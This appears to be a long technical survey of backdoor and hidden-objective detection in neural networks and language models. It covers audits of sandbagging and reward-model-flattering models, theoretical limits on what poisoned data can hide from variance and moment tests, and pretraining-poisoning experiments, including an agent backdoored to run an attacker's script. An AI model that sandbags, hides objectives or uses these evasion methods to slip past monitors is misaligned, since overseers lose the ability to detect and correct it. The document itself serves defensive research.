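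Natural trojans caused many false positives, especially in the second image round, where the test team had not used adversarial training to make the models resistant to small malicious changes. Purdue's Ex-Ray tries to filter out these false positives. Suppose a scanner finds a pattern that makes a network classify cats as dogs. Ex-Ray uses clean images to find the smallest set of internal units that distinguishes the two classes. Exchanging these units' activations between a cat image and a dog image makes the network classify each as the other. Ex-Ray then finds the units that distinguish cats with the pattern from cats without it. If the two sets overlap substantially, it treats the pattern as natural.

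Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of one scanner by 17–41%. But Ex-Ray relies on planted triggers being different from the natural features of the target class. If the target class were dogs, for example, an attacker might be able to hide a real backdoor from Ex-Ray by choosing a trigger with dog-like features.

To reduce such confusion, the test team tried to make its models accurate and resistant to adversarial changes. This made the scores easier to interpret, but probably also made the test easier than checking models from a public repository, which may not have been prepared this way. The Purdue team found that patches nobody had planted could work more than half the time in ordinary object detectors. Its reconstructions of real triggers often worked only 50–70% of the time, so success rates alone were not always enough to tell real triggers from these patches.

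### The audit of a model with a hidden objective

TrojAI's detectors only had to estimate how likely a model was to have a backdoor, whereas the auditors of the Claude 3.5 Haiku model that flatters reward models had to explain what was wrong with it. Anthropic gave the model to four teams, who knew that it had a problem but not what the problem was. Three of the teams could also examine a representative sample of its training data. After a period of open investigation, Anthropic told each team about one of the model's 52 odd behaviours and asked the team to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause.

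The three teams with training data succeeded, and the one without it failed. Each successful team made its breakthrough by finding the small set of documents that described the flaws in reward models. The teams could then read the full list or prompt the model for all its information on the subject.

The best-performing team needed only one researcher working for 90 minutes. It gave the model a sentence about an AI "with potentially concerning behaviors" and used a sparse autoencoder to see which features became active. The training texts that activated one of these features most strongly were about biases in reward models. An ordinary search of the training data for texts similar in meaning to the same sentence worked just as well, although Anthropic had at first thought the autoencoder method had extracted concealed knowledge from the model.

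The autoencoder was more useful for explaining a particular answer. When the model added chocolate to an omelette recipe, searching for similar texts found only more recipes. The autoencoder showed that features related to reward-model biases were also active, and switching them on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

Outlier statistics played no part in the successes Anthropic describes. The training data was a contaminated sample, since a small minority of its documents were incriminating, but the teams found those documents by their subject matter. Anthropic warns that a real hidden objective may not come with a small set of documents that explains it. Only one team lacked the data, so its failure might have been partly due to the team itself.

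### Comparing a model with its clean twin

In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) gave auditors pairs of models that performed about equally well on ordinary tasks. One model in each pair had an undesired behaviour, and the auditors had to say which, with hints available. The activation-matched reference models described earlier are meant to provide a twin for comparison when the auditor has only the suspect model.

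In the first round, the tampered image classifiers had learned to label any picture with a red triangle in the corner as a truck. The most successful method changed every pixel slightly in the direction that increased a model's error, then compared how badly the two models in each pair did. It picked the right model 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After a hint that truck labels were unusually common in the poisoned data, the auditors looked only at trucks and got every pair right, but they still could not reconstruct the triangle. Comparing which pixels influenced the models gave the right answer for 11 of 15 pairs. Guessing would do at least this well about 6% of the time.

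The auditors had more trouble with language models. They did extract one model's secret instructions without hints, by making it continue what looked like a private scratchpad. In the next round, they immediately identified the model with the hidden behaviour because it accidentally had extra adapter layers that its twin lacked, but they did not work out that it had learned to promise cures for incurable diseases. After a hint to ask for stories about cancer patients, they found only that it tended to write happy endings.

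With hints about the context, the auditors discovered that another model promoted Tide detergent. In the last round, they needed very strong hints to find that a model had lost its knowledge of Harry Potter, which they did by comparing how well each model predicted book titles. Methods that examined the models' internal activations or gradients gave weak evidence at best in these rounds, even with a twin for comparison.

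Successful detectors and auditors in TrojAI and these audits mostly relied on information from outside the suspect model: labelled models, training data, a clean twin, or a good guess about the trigger or the behaviour.

### Innocent models and automated auditors

In the blind audit by Taylor and colleagues, the auditors made false accusations even though they had a reference model, a weaker one that they knew was benign. Two of the five audited models sandbagged (deliberately did badly on some ability tests) unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but could have distracting quirks, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

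After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They had missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging. Probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, but the double negatives also triggered them.

In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the auditors could train the models. Fine-tuning a sandbagger on a single correct answer from a test restored its full performance on that test, which exposed the sandbagger the auditors had missed. But some models that were not sandbagging also improved, and the auditors ended up classifying two of the five models correctly, the same score they would have had if they had labelled every model a sandbagger.

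AI systems can also carry out the audits. Sheshadri and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate each of their models 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The agent made ten guesses each time, and an investigation counted as a success if any of them was right. The success rate was 35.5% with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text.

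None of the 13 sets included an outlier test. Some models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On these models, tools that read or altered activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. The best tool also worked mainly on the document-trained models, possibly because they had memorised descriptions of their own behaviour. It reached 86.6% on one group of them.

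That benchmark includes no innocent models, so it cannot measure how often the agent would falsely accuse one. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) allows its blind auditor, also a language model, to answer that there is no hidden behaviour. But it instructs the auditor to commit to the most likely hidden behaviour even when the evidence is weak, which could lead it to accuse more innocent models.

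## What an adversary who knows the test can still hide

In TrojAI, the test team trained its models before the competitors submitted their detectors, so the detectors could adapt to the backdoors. A real attacker can study a published detector first, and attackers who designed around a known detector have defeated it in both image and language models. A better detection test would close some of the gaps they used, but there are theoretical reasons to expect others to stay open.

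### The order of moves

Robust statistics assumes an adversary who knows the defender's method. Canonne and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, even for adversaries who can't see the data. The filter's guarantee still holds, because knowing the method doesn't let the adversary move the mean far without adding measurable variance.

An adversary can draw the bad points from the clean distribution itself. No method, however slow, can then pick them out, so finding every bad point cannot be guaranteed in the worst case. Such points do not harm an estimate of the mean, but a backdoor can be harmful even if the mean stays the same. Deriving a detection guarantee from the estimation guarantee would require showing that a working backdoor always shifts the representations enough to notice.

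### What a variance test leaves uncaught

Suppose the clean representations have variance 1 in every direction, the poisoned group is equally wide, and the defender raises an alarm only if the variance in some direction exceeds 1 + s. The allowance s is there to cover sampling noise and natural variation. The group adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance, so it escapes whenever

‖Δ‖ ≤ √(s / (ε(1 − ε))).

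With s = 1, a group that makes up 5% of the sample can hide 4.6 standard deviations from the clean mean. A 1% group can hide 10 away, and a group of one point in 10,000 can hide 100 away. These groups move the overall mean by about 0.23, 0.1 and 0.01 standard deviations. As a group's share ε of the sample shrinks, the distance at which it can hide grows as 1/√ε, while the error it can cause in the estimated mean shrinks as √ε. The gap between estimating well and detecting well is therefore widest for rare behaviours.

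In real data, even a large group of poisoned images may be detectable only by a thin margin. Tran and colleagues report that marked aeroplanes labelled as birds moved the mean representation for that label by about 6.2 units. Their other figures fit 500 marked images among 5,500, which puts the means of the two groups about 68 units apart. At that distance, the poison added about 384 to the variance along the line between them, while the largest natural variance was about 265. If the means had been 57 units apart, about a sixth closer, the poison would have added only about 265, and the top eigenvector might no longer have pointed towards it. Whitening might still recover the signal.

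### Hiding in one direction among thousands

A defender can also check moments higher than the variance, which are the averages of the cubes, fourth powers and so on of the points' positions along a line. Suppose 5% of the points lie in two thin layers, one standard deviation either side of the centre along a secret direction, and everything else is Gaussian. The mean, variance and third moment along that direction are then the same as for clean data, but the fourth moment is about 2.9 instead of 3. In 4,096 dimensions, however, a randomly chosen direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with the secret one. Along such a direction, the difference in the fourth moment is multiplied by the fourth power of that cosine, which reduces it from 0.1 to about six billionths.

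Researchers study how hard such directions are to find by restricting algorithms to statistical queries. A statistical query is a function q that assigns each point a value between −1 and 1. The algorithm receives only the average of q over the distribution, with an error of up to some tolerance τ. For example, a query can estimate the share of points that lie more than two standard deviations out along a given line. Most standard methods, including spectral methods and the filter, can work from these averages alone.

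In *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016) considered distributions that are Gaussian in every direction except a hidden one, along which the distribution has some other shape whose first m moments match those of a Gaussian. They proved that an algorithm limited to statistical queries needs either a number of queries exponential in some power of the dimension d, or answers accurate to about d^(−(m+1)/4). Averaging N samples gives an error of about 1/√N, so reaching that accuracy takes about d^((m+1)/2) samples. Unlike the cryptographic results, this bound does not depend on an unproven assumption, but it applies only to statistical query algorithms.

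The proof uses the fact that a high-dimensional space contains exponentially many directions nearly at right angles to each other. For any single query, the correct answer is nearly the same as for a pure Gaussian, except for a small minority of possible hidden directions. An oracle could therefore give the pure Gaussian's answer every time and stay within the tolerance, and each query would rule out very few directions. Matching more moments makes the answers even closer, so the defender needs more accuracy and therefore more data.

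Checking higher moments forces a hidden group closer to the rest. If a share ε of the points lies at an average distance a along some line, it contributes at least εa⁴ to the fourth moment. For that moment to stay at the Gaussian value of 3, a can be at most (3/ε)^(1/4). The table applies this reasoning to a group that makes up one in 10,000 points in 4,096 dimensions. Its sample sizes come from the statistical-query bound and leave out constant factors.

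| Highest moment that must look Gaussian | Greatest distance of the group, in standard deviations | Samples needed to check that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 4,000 |
| 4 | 13 | 17 million |
| 6 | 7.3 | 69 billion |
| 8 | 5.7 | 280 trillion |

*SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) describes a construction whose distances grow at the same rate as the upper limit in the middle column as the group shrinks, so that limit is not just a loose bound.

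With unlimited computation, the number of samples the defender needs hardly depends on how many moments match. According to *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025), a number proportional to the dimension d is enough under mild conditions. The defender runs a one-dimensional test along each direction in a fine grid. But the number of directions grows exponentially with d, and for d = 4,096, even 2^d has more than 1,200 digits.

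Some efficient tests do better than the statistical-query bound. The 2025 paper studies tests that compute a polynomial of limited degree from the whole sample and compare it with a threshold. In some cases these tests need only about d^(m/4) samples, roughly the square root of the number above, though the paper proves that they can't do much better in general. The 2024 paper describes a larger exception, which occurs when every point's position along the hidden direction takes one of a set of separate, exact values. Lattice-based methods can then find the direction quickly from about d samples, however many moments match.

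The cryptographic backdoors described earlier also hide a direction, and the lattice assumptions behind them still look sound. Anthropic published a new quantum attack on lattice-based encryption in November 2026, but Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that it poses no immediate threat.

### Control over the representations

The lower bounds show that hard-to-detect arrangements of points exist. Whether an attacker can get a useful network to produce one depends on how much of the network they control.

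An attacker who only supplies data can choose the poisoned inputs, their labels and their number, but the defender's training run determines their representations. The attacker also has little control over the representations of the clean points. If the clean points had variance 1 in every direction and the defender could measure variance perfectly, the poisoned points would need an average squared distance from the clean mean of at most 1 in every direction to avoid raising the variance. Their mean could then be at most one standard deviation from the clean mean.

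The distance limit in the table's first row is as high as 100 because the attacker can move the clean points too. For one point in 10,000 to sit that far out without raising the variance, the other 9,999 must have almost no spread in that direction. A malicious trainer could in principle arrange this, since the weights determine the clean representations as well as the triggered ones. The trainer can also keep adjusting the weights until the network passes a known test. The theorems don't show that a network arranged this way would still do its ordinary job well, and nobody has proved that a large language model could.

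A model can end up hiding a behaviour from a test without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer adds a detector's score to the training objective to discourage a hidden behaviour. Training can lower the score by removing the behaviour or by changing how the network represents it, and nothing in the objective favours removal. Repeated testing can have a similar effect even if the score is never part of the objective. If a developer's data produce the behaviour in every training run and the detector misses one case in ten, retraining until the detector finds nothing will take ten runs on average and will always end with a model that has the behaviour.

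This third case doesn't fit the usual picture of an adversary, because it doesn't require anyone to know the test and plan around it. The developer only has to use the result to decide which model to keep. The developer can avoid the problem by holding a detector back until the end and using it once, but only if a bad result leads to something other than another attempt with the same data.

### What hiding costs

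A hidden behaviour must still change the network's output when triggered, which limits how well an adversary can conceal it. The later layers of a network depend on the input only through the representations they receive, so a triggered prompt can't have exactly the same representations as a prompt that gets a different answer. If the later layers magnify differences by at most a factor of L, changing the output by γ requires changing the representations by at least γ/L.

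This minimum may be tiny, because L can be very large in a deep network. It also applies to the difference between a triggered input and the same input without the trigger, whereas an outlier test compares the triggered input with the whole clean cloud. A change large enough to switch the behaviour on can still leave the point well inside the cloud. If a good clean reference exists, comparing the suspect model with it should therefore be harder to evade than looking for outliers. The evasive Harry Potter models described earlier give this some support, because their backdoors became unreliable.

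Hiding a backdoor may also make it easier to remove. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) argues that researchers underestimate defences by studying detection and removal separately. An attacker who adds fewer poisoned examples makes the backdoor harder to detect but less likely to survive repair.

The repair method trains a copy of the suspect model to have representations as different as possible from the original's, while staying accurate on a small set of trusted images (1% of the training data on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on ImageNet). It worked against all six poisoning attacks tested and lowered accuracy by at most 2%. But these were existing attacks, not designed to counter this repair, so the results are better evidence for the trade-off than for how the method would fare against an informed attacker.

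The trade-off is also weaker for an attacker who controls the weights. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that such an attacker can make a backdoor harder to detect and harder to remove than a data poisoner can. They note that nobody knows how well the provably undetectable backdoors would survive repair.

### Does training force a signature to appear?

In 2018, Tran and colleagues suggested that training itself amplifies a planted mark, which would roughly supply the missing link between harm and visibility. In their view, anyone who wanted an undetectable attack would have to rule out spectral signatures or show that training never creates them. If this were true of every backdoor, an attacker who supplied data would face the same dilemma as an adversary trying to corrupt a mean.

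The training objective doesn't require the separation that the test detects. To label a marked aeroplane a bird, the network has to move the image's representation away from those of unmarked aeroplanes and towards those of birds. A representation indistinguishable from a real bird's in the last hidden layer would satisfy the objective just as well as a separate one, and Δ would then be zero at that layer. Earlier layers have to carry some information about the mark, but its effect there can be small compared with the natural variation.

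Where a signature appears, it comes from the way ordinary training tends to solve the problem. A network that still represents the aeroplane's wings, and adds a strong response to the mark, will place the image apart from real birds. This seems to be common with simple marks, and the early experiments support it. But the claim that every backdoor leaves a signature doesn't fit the backdoors that SPECTRE almost entirely missed, or the attacks that left little separation in the tests by Tajalli and colleagues.

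The conjecture is therefore best read as describing what usually happens when the attacker doesn't plan for the test. It gives no protection against a malicious trainer, who can change the training objective.

### Secret tests, independent networks and retraining

A defender might respond by keeping something secret. Keeping the data secret has limited value in theory. In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, Blanc and Valiant (2024) prove that any method that works against adversaries who corrupt a sample without seeing it also works against adversaries who see it first, if the defender collects a larger sample and runs the method on a random part of it. The adversary can tailor the corrupted points to the full sample but can't predict which points the defender will use.

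The larger sample need only be polynomial in the original size, but in the proof it grows as the fourth power, so a method that uses 1,000 points could need a trillion, before other factors. Some increase is unavoidable. Suppose a defender wants to estimate how many of a million possible values a uniform distribution uses, while an adversary deletes part of the data. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the defender needs about 1,000 samples if the adversary can't see them and about a million if it can. Hiding the sample can therefore greatly reduce the data needed for some problems, but it doesn't change which problems can be solved with a polynomial amount.

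Both kinds of adversary know the algorithm, so these results don't cover a defender who keeps the test secret. A secret test should help against an attacker who has tuned a model to pass one published detector. It would help much less against the hidden-direction distributions, which defeat nearly every efficient statistical query at once when the defender doesn't know the direction. Testing secret directions chosen at random doesn't change this, since the distribution shows nothing unusual along almost all of them.

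A defender who has the training data can limit the adversary's control more directly by training a new network from different random weights and looking for outliers in its representations. A malicious trainer who shaped the original network's representations has no such power over the new network's. A malicious data supplier has to choose poisoned examples that won't stand out in a network that hasn't been trained yet.

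This works well only if the new network learns from the suspect data. If it learns only from trusted data, nothing in its training amplifies the mark, and the poisoned images may stand out no better than they did in the raw pixels. Using several networks also helps less than it would if their failures were independent. Three independent networks that each miss the poison one time in five would all miss it less than 1% of the time, but these networks learn from the same examples and will probably all miss poison that resembles a natural feature, like the hats on the cats.

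In fresh retraining, the defender discards the suspect weights and trains a new model. This removes whatever a malicious trainer did to the weights or the random numbers, provided that the defender runs the new training and controls its code. The attacker is then no more powerful than someone who supplied data. Retraining is the strongest of the three replies against tampering with the weights, and it doesn't depend on detecting anything. It is also the most expensive, and customers who bought a model because they couldn't train one can't use it.

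Retraining on the same poisoned data will usually plant the same backdoor again. Training on a random subset doesn't prevent this, because the share of poisoned examples stays about the same, although their number falls. If a hidden behaviour arose from ordinary data and an ordinary objective, a second training run may well produce it too.

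## How the guarantees change at the scale of frontier models

The run-time guarantee based on VC dimension gets weaker as a model grows, and TrojAI's weight statistics stopped being informative in large models. For methods that screen training data, the size of the data set matters more than the size of the model. Experiments since 2025 suggest that a simple backdoor needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed share of the data, so the poisoned share falls as the data set grows.

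### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens of training data per weight, which earlier research had found makes good use of a fixed computing budget. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times.

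Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. A backdoored model should therefore write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The rise was over 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

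The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-weight one, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The experiment included only three document counts, so the true minimum could have moved anywhere between 100 and 250 as the models grew. That would still be a small change compared with the growth in clean data. One likely reason the minimum changed so little is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution.

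A second experiment more directly separated the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share. Souly and colleagues taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger, with poison making up between 0.1% and 5% of the data. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed, whatever their share. Similarly, when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

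These backdoors, writing gibberish and switching languages, are simple to learn and easy to measure straight after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Souly and colleagues did not test whether they would survive the later stages that turn the model into an assistant, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch. Frontier models also have far more than 13 billion weights. An ordinary filter for garbled text would probably catch documents full of random tokens without robust statistics.

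Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* and included the later stages of training. They trained agents that carry out requests by running commands on a computer. The poisoned data trained the agents to download and run an attacker's script whenever a file path contained the word "anthropic". It made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, and all the later training was clean. The largest agent, with 4 billion weights, issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the agent with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1% for the one with 0.6 billion. When the trigger was ten rare characters instead, the largest agent's figure was only 10.5%.

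All three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so this did not replicate the constant-number result, but it does suggest that a larger model learns more from the same amount of poison. The largest agent still had some success when poison made up only 0.0005% of the data, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 in the 250 documents. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a similar result for fine-tuning, where a model with 7 billion weights needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion, although some settings were run only once.

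The poison Hu and colleagues used would also be harder to filter. Their more successful design stated the trigger and the command in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software fix, as if documenting normal behaviour. To make the backdoor work in many situations, they varied the documents across 10,000 topics and 50 styles. That variety might also keep the documents from forming the tight group in a model's representations that a spectral test needs.

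### What the separation lemma requires at this share

The separation lemma requires ‖Δ‖² to be at least 6σ²/ε. To apply it here, we treat each document as one point and assume that clean and poisoned documents have the same average length. The table compares the distance the lemma requires with the error in the mean that robust estimation allows, which is of order σ√ε. Its last row assumes that 250 poisoned documents would still be enough in a training set of 20 trillion tokens, which nobody has tested.

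| Data set with 250 poisoned examples | Contamination share | Distance the lemma requires | Order of error in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label of CIFAR-10 | 5% | 11σ | 0.2σ |
| Text for a model with 600 million weights | 0.0035% | 410σ | 0.006σ |
| Text for a model with 13 billion weights | 0.00016% | 1,900σ | 0.001σ |
| 20 trillion tokens of text | 0.000002% | 17,000σ | 0.0001σ |

By the third row, the poison is so rare that robust estimation offers almost no benefit. The text for the 13-billion-weight model would amount to about 155 million documents. With that many documents and 10,000-dimensional representations, random sampling alone would put the ordinary mean about 0.008σ from the true mean, several times the error in the table.

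The finite-sample version of the lemma requires on the order of (d log n)/ε points. Since εn is the number of poisoned points, at least on the order of d log n points must be poisoned. With 250 poisoned points and thousands of dimensions, this condition fails however much clean text the defender collects.

### When the top eigenvector can reveal a small group

A more optimistic calculation than the lemma's assumes that the clean points are Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction, and that k of the n points are poisoned by shifting them by the same vector Δ. Statisticians call this a spiked covariance model because the poison increases the variance along Δ and leaves it equal in all perpendicular directions.

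Measure distances in units of σ. The group then adds about (k/n)‖Δ‖² to the variance along Δ. This has to stand out from the chance differences in variance between directions. According to random matrix theory, the top eigenvector starts to point towards the group only when the added variance exceeds √(d/n). Multiplying both sides by n/k gives

‖Δ‖² > √(dn)/k.

For a data set like one label of CIFAR-10, with d = 4,096, n = 5,250 and k = 250, the right-hand side is about 18.5, so the group must lie more than about 4σ away. This helps explain why spectral methods could work on 5,000 images per label when the theorem required at least 82,000. With d = 10,000 and a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, the right-hand side is about 12,600, so the group must lie more than about 112σ away.

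Below the threshold, the top eigenvector is essentially unrelated to the poison, but the poisoned points become obvious not far above it. When ‖Δ‖ = 159σ, which makes ‖Δ‖² twice the threshold, the eigenvector has a cosine of about 0.87 with the true direction, and the poisoned points lie about 138σ out along it.

Under the same assumptions, two simpler tests do better on the billion documents. If the defender knows the direction of Δ, projecting every point onto it is enough. Only about one clean point in a billion lies more than 6σ along that direction, so a group at about 6σ would stand out. If the direction is unknown, the defender can measure each vector's length. A clean point's squared length is close to 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 141. A shift of 30σ adds 900 to it, which is more than six of those standard deviations.

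| Test | 5,250 images, 4,096 dimensions | A billion documents, 10,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvector | 4σ | 112σ |
| Length of each vector | 18σ | 30σ |
| Known direction | 3.5σ | 6σ |

For the last two tests, the table gives the distance at which half of the group passes a cut-off set so that about one clean point exceeds it. The top eigenvector works better than the length test on the images, but worse on the documents. The eigenvector combines evidence from the whole group, which helps when the group is 5% of the sample. When the group makes up only one in four million points, chance fluctuations in the other points outweigh that evidence, and examining points one at a time works better. An attacker would have to plant about 3,700 documents in the second data set before the eigenvector became the better test.

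All these figures are idealised, because they assume round Gaussian clouds, independent points and the same shift for every poisoned document. They help in comparing tests and seeing how the difficulty grows, but they do not predict what a detector would find in a real model. Souly and colleagues measured the models' output, so their results do not show how far apart the representations were.

### Why real activations are harder to screen

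The distribution of a language model's activations is far from spherical. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), every transformer examined so far has a handful of coordinates with values hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest in Llama-3-8B were 30 to 40. Both models are far smaller than frontier ones, and they differ so much that it is risky to guess how large the values would be in a larger model.

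A huge activation value distorts a variance test only if it varies across the sample. If a coordinate is 8,000 for every input, subtracting the mean removes it. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes these values as largely independent of the input's content, but they tend to occur at a single token position, so a sample that mixes positions can have high variance. Suppose one vector in a thousand has the value 8,000 in some coordinate and the rest have values near zero. The variance along that coordinate is then about 64,000. Poisoned documents that make up 0.00016% of the sample would have to lie about 200,000 units from the clean ones to add as much variance.

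A defender can reduce the problem by taking the last token of every document or by leaving the largest coordinates out of the analysis, but neither solves it completely. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) notes that massive activations can appear in the middle of an input in models that also process sound or images. A malicious trainer who knew which coordinates the defender ignored could put the backdoor's signal in them.

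Variance can also be very uneven across directions. *Model Internal Sleuthing* found that one or two directions accounted for 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers of models with large activations there, while models without such activations needed hundreds of directions. If one direction out of 4,096 holds half of the total variance and the others share the rest equally, it has 4,095 times the variance of any other. Whitening corrects for this. When the contamination share is very small, the ordinary covariance of a large sample may be good enough for whitening, because the poison hardly affects it.

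Developers may be able to avoid some of these outliers. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a model with 1.4 billion weights that was trained on a trillion tokens without developing the usual outliers. This was because its developers had replaced the standard optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights.

Heavy tails are harder to correct, because whitening equalises the variances but leaves the tails heavy. Among a billion points from a bell curve, the furthest in a given direction should be about 6σ out. If the points follow Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a similar-looking curve with heavier tails, the furthest should be about 77σ out. The test along a known direction would then need a separation more than ten times as large.

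Some of the published measurements show how average activation varies between units, but an outlier test depends on how often a single unit takes an extreme value. *Less is MoE* (2026) recorded the average activation of about two million internal units in a Qwen model on 128 mathematics problems. The median was 0.17, while the top 1% of units averaged at least 1.17. Rescaling each unit would remove that difference. The filter's failure on the small language models that Anderson and Phillips tested is more direct evidence that real text breaks the Gaussian assumption.

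Legitimate minorities in the data are probably the hardest problem. If a rare language makes up 0.001% of a billion documents, it has 10,000 documents, 40 times as many as an attack that uses 250. At the same distance from the mean, the language would add 40 times as much variance, so the poisoned documents would have to lie more than six times as far away to add the same amount. A web-scale data set also contains chess notation, spam, chemical formulas and templates copied across thousands of pages. Any of these groups can be larger and more unusual than the poisoned documents, especially if the attacker writes ordinary prose. A defender who removed the most unusual documents first might delete a rare language before removing any of the poisoned ones.

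### What could bring the guarantees back within reach

Splitting the data by topic or source raises ε in any group where the poison is concentrated. If all 250 poisoned documents come from one website that contributes 100,000 documents, for example, ε for that website is 0.25%. The lemma then requires a separation of about 49σ, and the threshold for the top eigenvector in 10,000 dimensions falls from 112σ to about 11σ.

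But an attacker who spreads the poison out can make splitting counterproductive. If the defender divides the billion documents into 100 equal groups and the attacker has put two or three poisoned ones in each, the threshold within a group rises to about 356σ. Grouping by source works best when publishing on many sites is expensive. Grouping by topic would be weak against the varied documents that Hu and colleagues used. Smaller groups also mean more work, since groups of 100,000 documents would give the defender 10,000 top eigenvectors to inspect, nearly all of them unrelated to poisoning.

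Better features can help more than fewer dimensions. The threshold for ‖Δ‖ grows only as the fourth root of d, so reducing 10,000 dimensions to 100 lowers it from 112σ to about 36σ, provided the reduction keeps the whole signal. A feature that doubles the separation helps as much as dividing the number of dimensions by 16. Candidates include measures of how a document changes the model's behaviour, as in the method of Khaddaj and colleagues, though training thousands of networks to estimate them is infeasible at this size.

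A trusted reference model reduces the natural variation instead. If it could predict 99% of the variance in each direction, the standard deviation of what remained would be a tenth of the original. A poisoned group that was 11 standard deviations away would then be about 110 of the new, smaller standard deviations away, nearly enough to meet the threshold for a billion documents. This assumes that the reference model does not also predict the effect of the poison. With pretraining data there is a serious risk that it would, because developers draw on the same public web, and a few hundred poisoned documents on popular sites could end up in the training data of both models.

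Robust statistics are much better suited to fine-tuning sets, which are often small, so an attacker's fixed number of examples makes up a larger share of the data. With 50 poisoned examples among 1,000 clean ones and 4,096 dimensions, the lemma requires a separation of about 11σ, and the top eigenvector's threshold is about 6σ. With 100,000 clean examples, these figures rise to about 110σ and 20σ. A developer could screen each contractor's data before combining it with the rest, which keeps the groups small and shows where any suspicious examples came from. Screening fine-tuning data does not protect against poison already in the pretraining data.

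In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues added one harmful question followed by a refusal for every harmful question that contained the trigger and was followed by an answer. If a defender grouped the data by topic and looked only at harmful questions, half would be poisoned. That share is too large for robust estimation, so the defender would do better to look for two clusters and read examples from each.

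### What developers report using

Leading developers describe methods that mostly look for known problems. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers of monitoring for OpenAI's internal use of its models: activation probes, a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. People then respond to the findings. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing as ways to test models. The plan in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* includes sandboxes, which isolate a model from other systems.

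*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) also describes activation probes in systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In both systems, a probe that needs little compute checks traffic first and passes suspicious cases to a language model. Anthropic's probes use all layers and screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Google DeepMind's use one middle layer and screen for cyberattacks. Both systems target misuse by people, not hidden objectives in the model.

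A linear probe tests along a known direction, so the calculation above gives some reason to prefer it to an open-ended search for outliers. Knowing the direction in advance accounts for the difference between 6σ and 112σ. But there is no particular reason to expect a probe trained to recognise weapons questions to respond to a file path that makes an agent run an attacker's script.

Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work that can help with safety in the near term. One reason, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading its output may reveal less. The team therefore wants better ways to monitor activations directly. Tools that translate activations into text already contribute to Anthropic's production monitors,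 but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. One model turns an activation vector into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. The pair is trained to make the rebuilt vector accurate. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model's activations represented the situation as an evaluation but its output did not mention this. In a separate test, automated auditors with the tool could successfully audit a deliberately misaligned model without the training data. In Anthropic's earlier blind audit, the one team without training data had failed. An auditor still has to choose which activations to translate,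 and a backdoor may produce revealing activations only when its trigger is present.

In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI describes the model's underlying alignment as the main way to avoid harm from misalignment in a large public release, and monitoring as an additional layer of protection.

OpenAI does not list a robust-statistics screen among its monitoring layers or kinds of test, and Anthropic's interpretability team does not include one in the priorities it sets out. Either company may still run one on its training data, since a developer would have a reason to keep a working screen secret.
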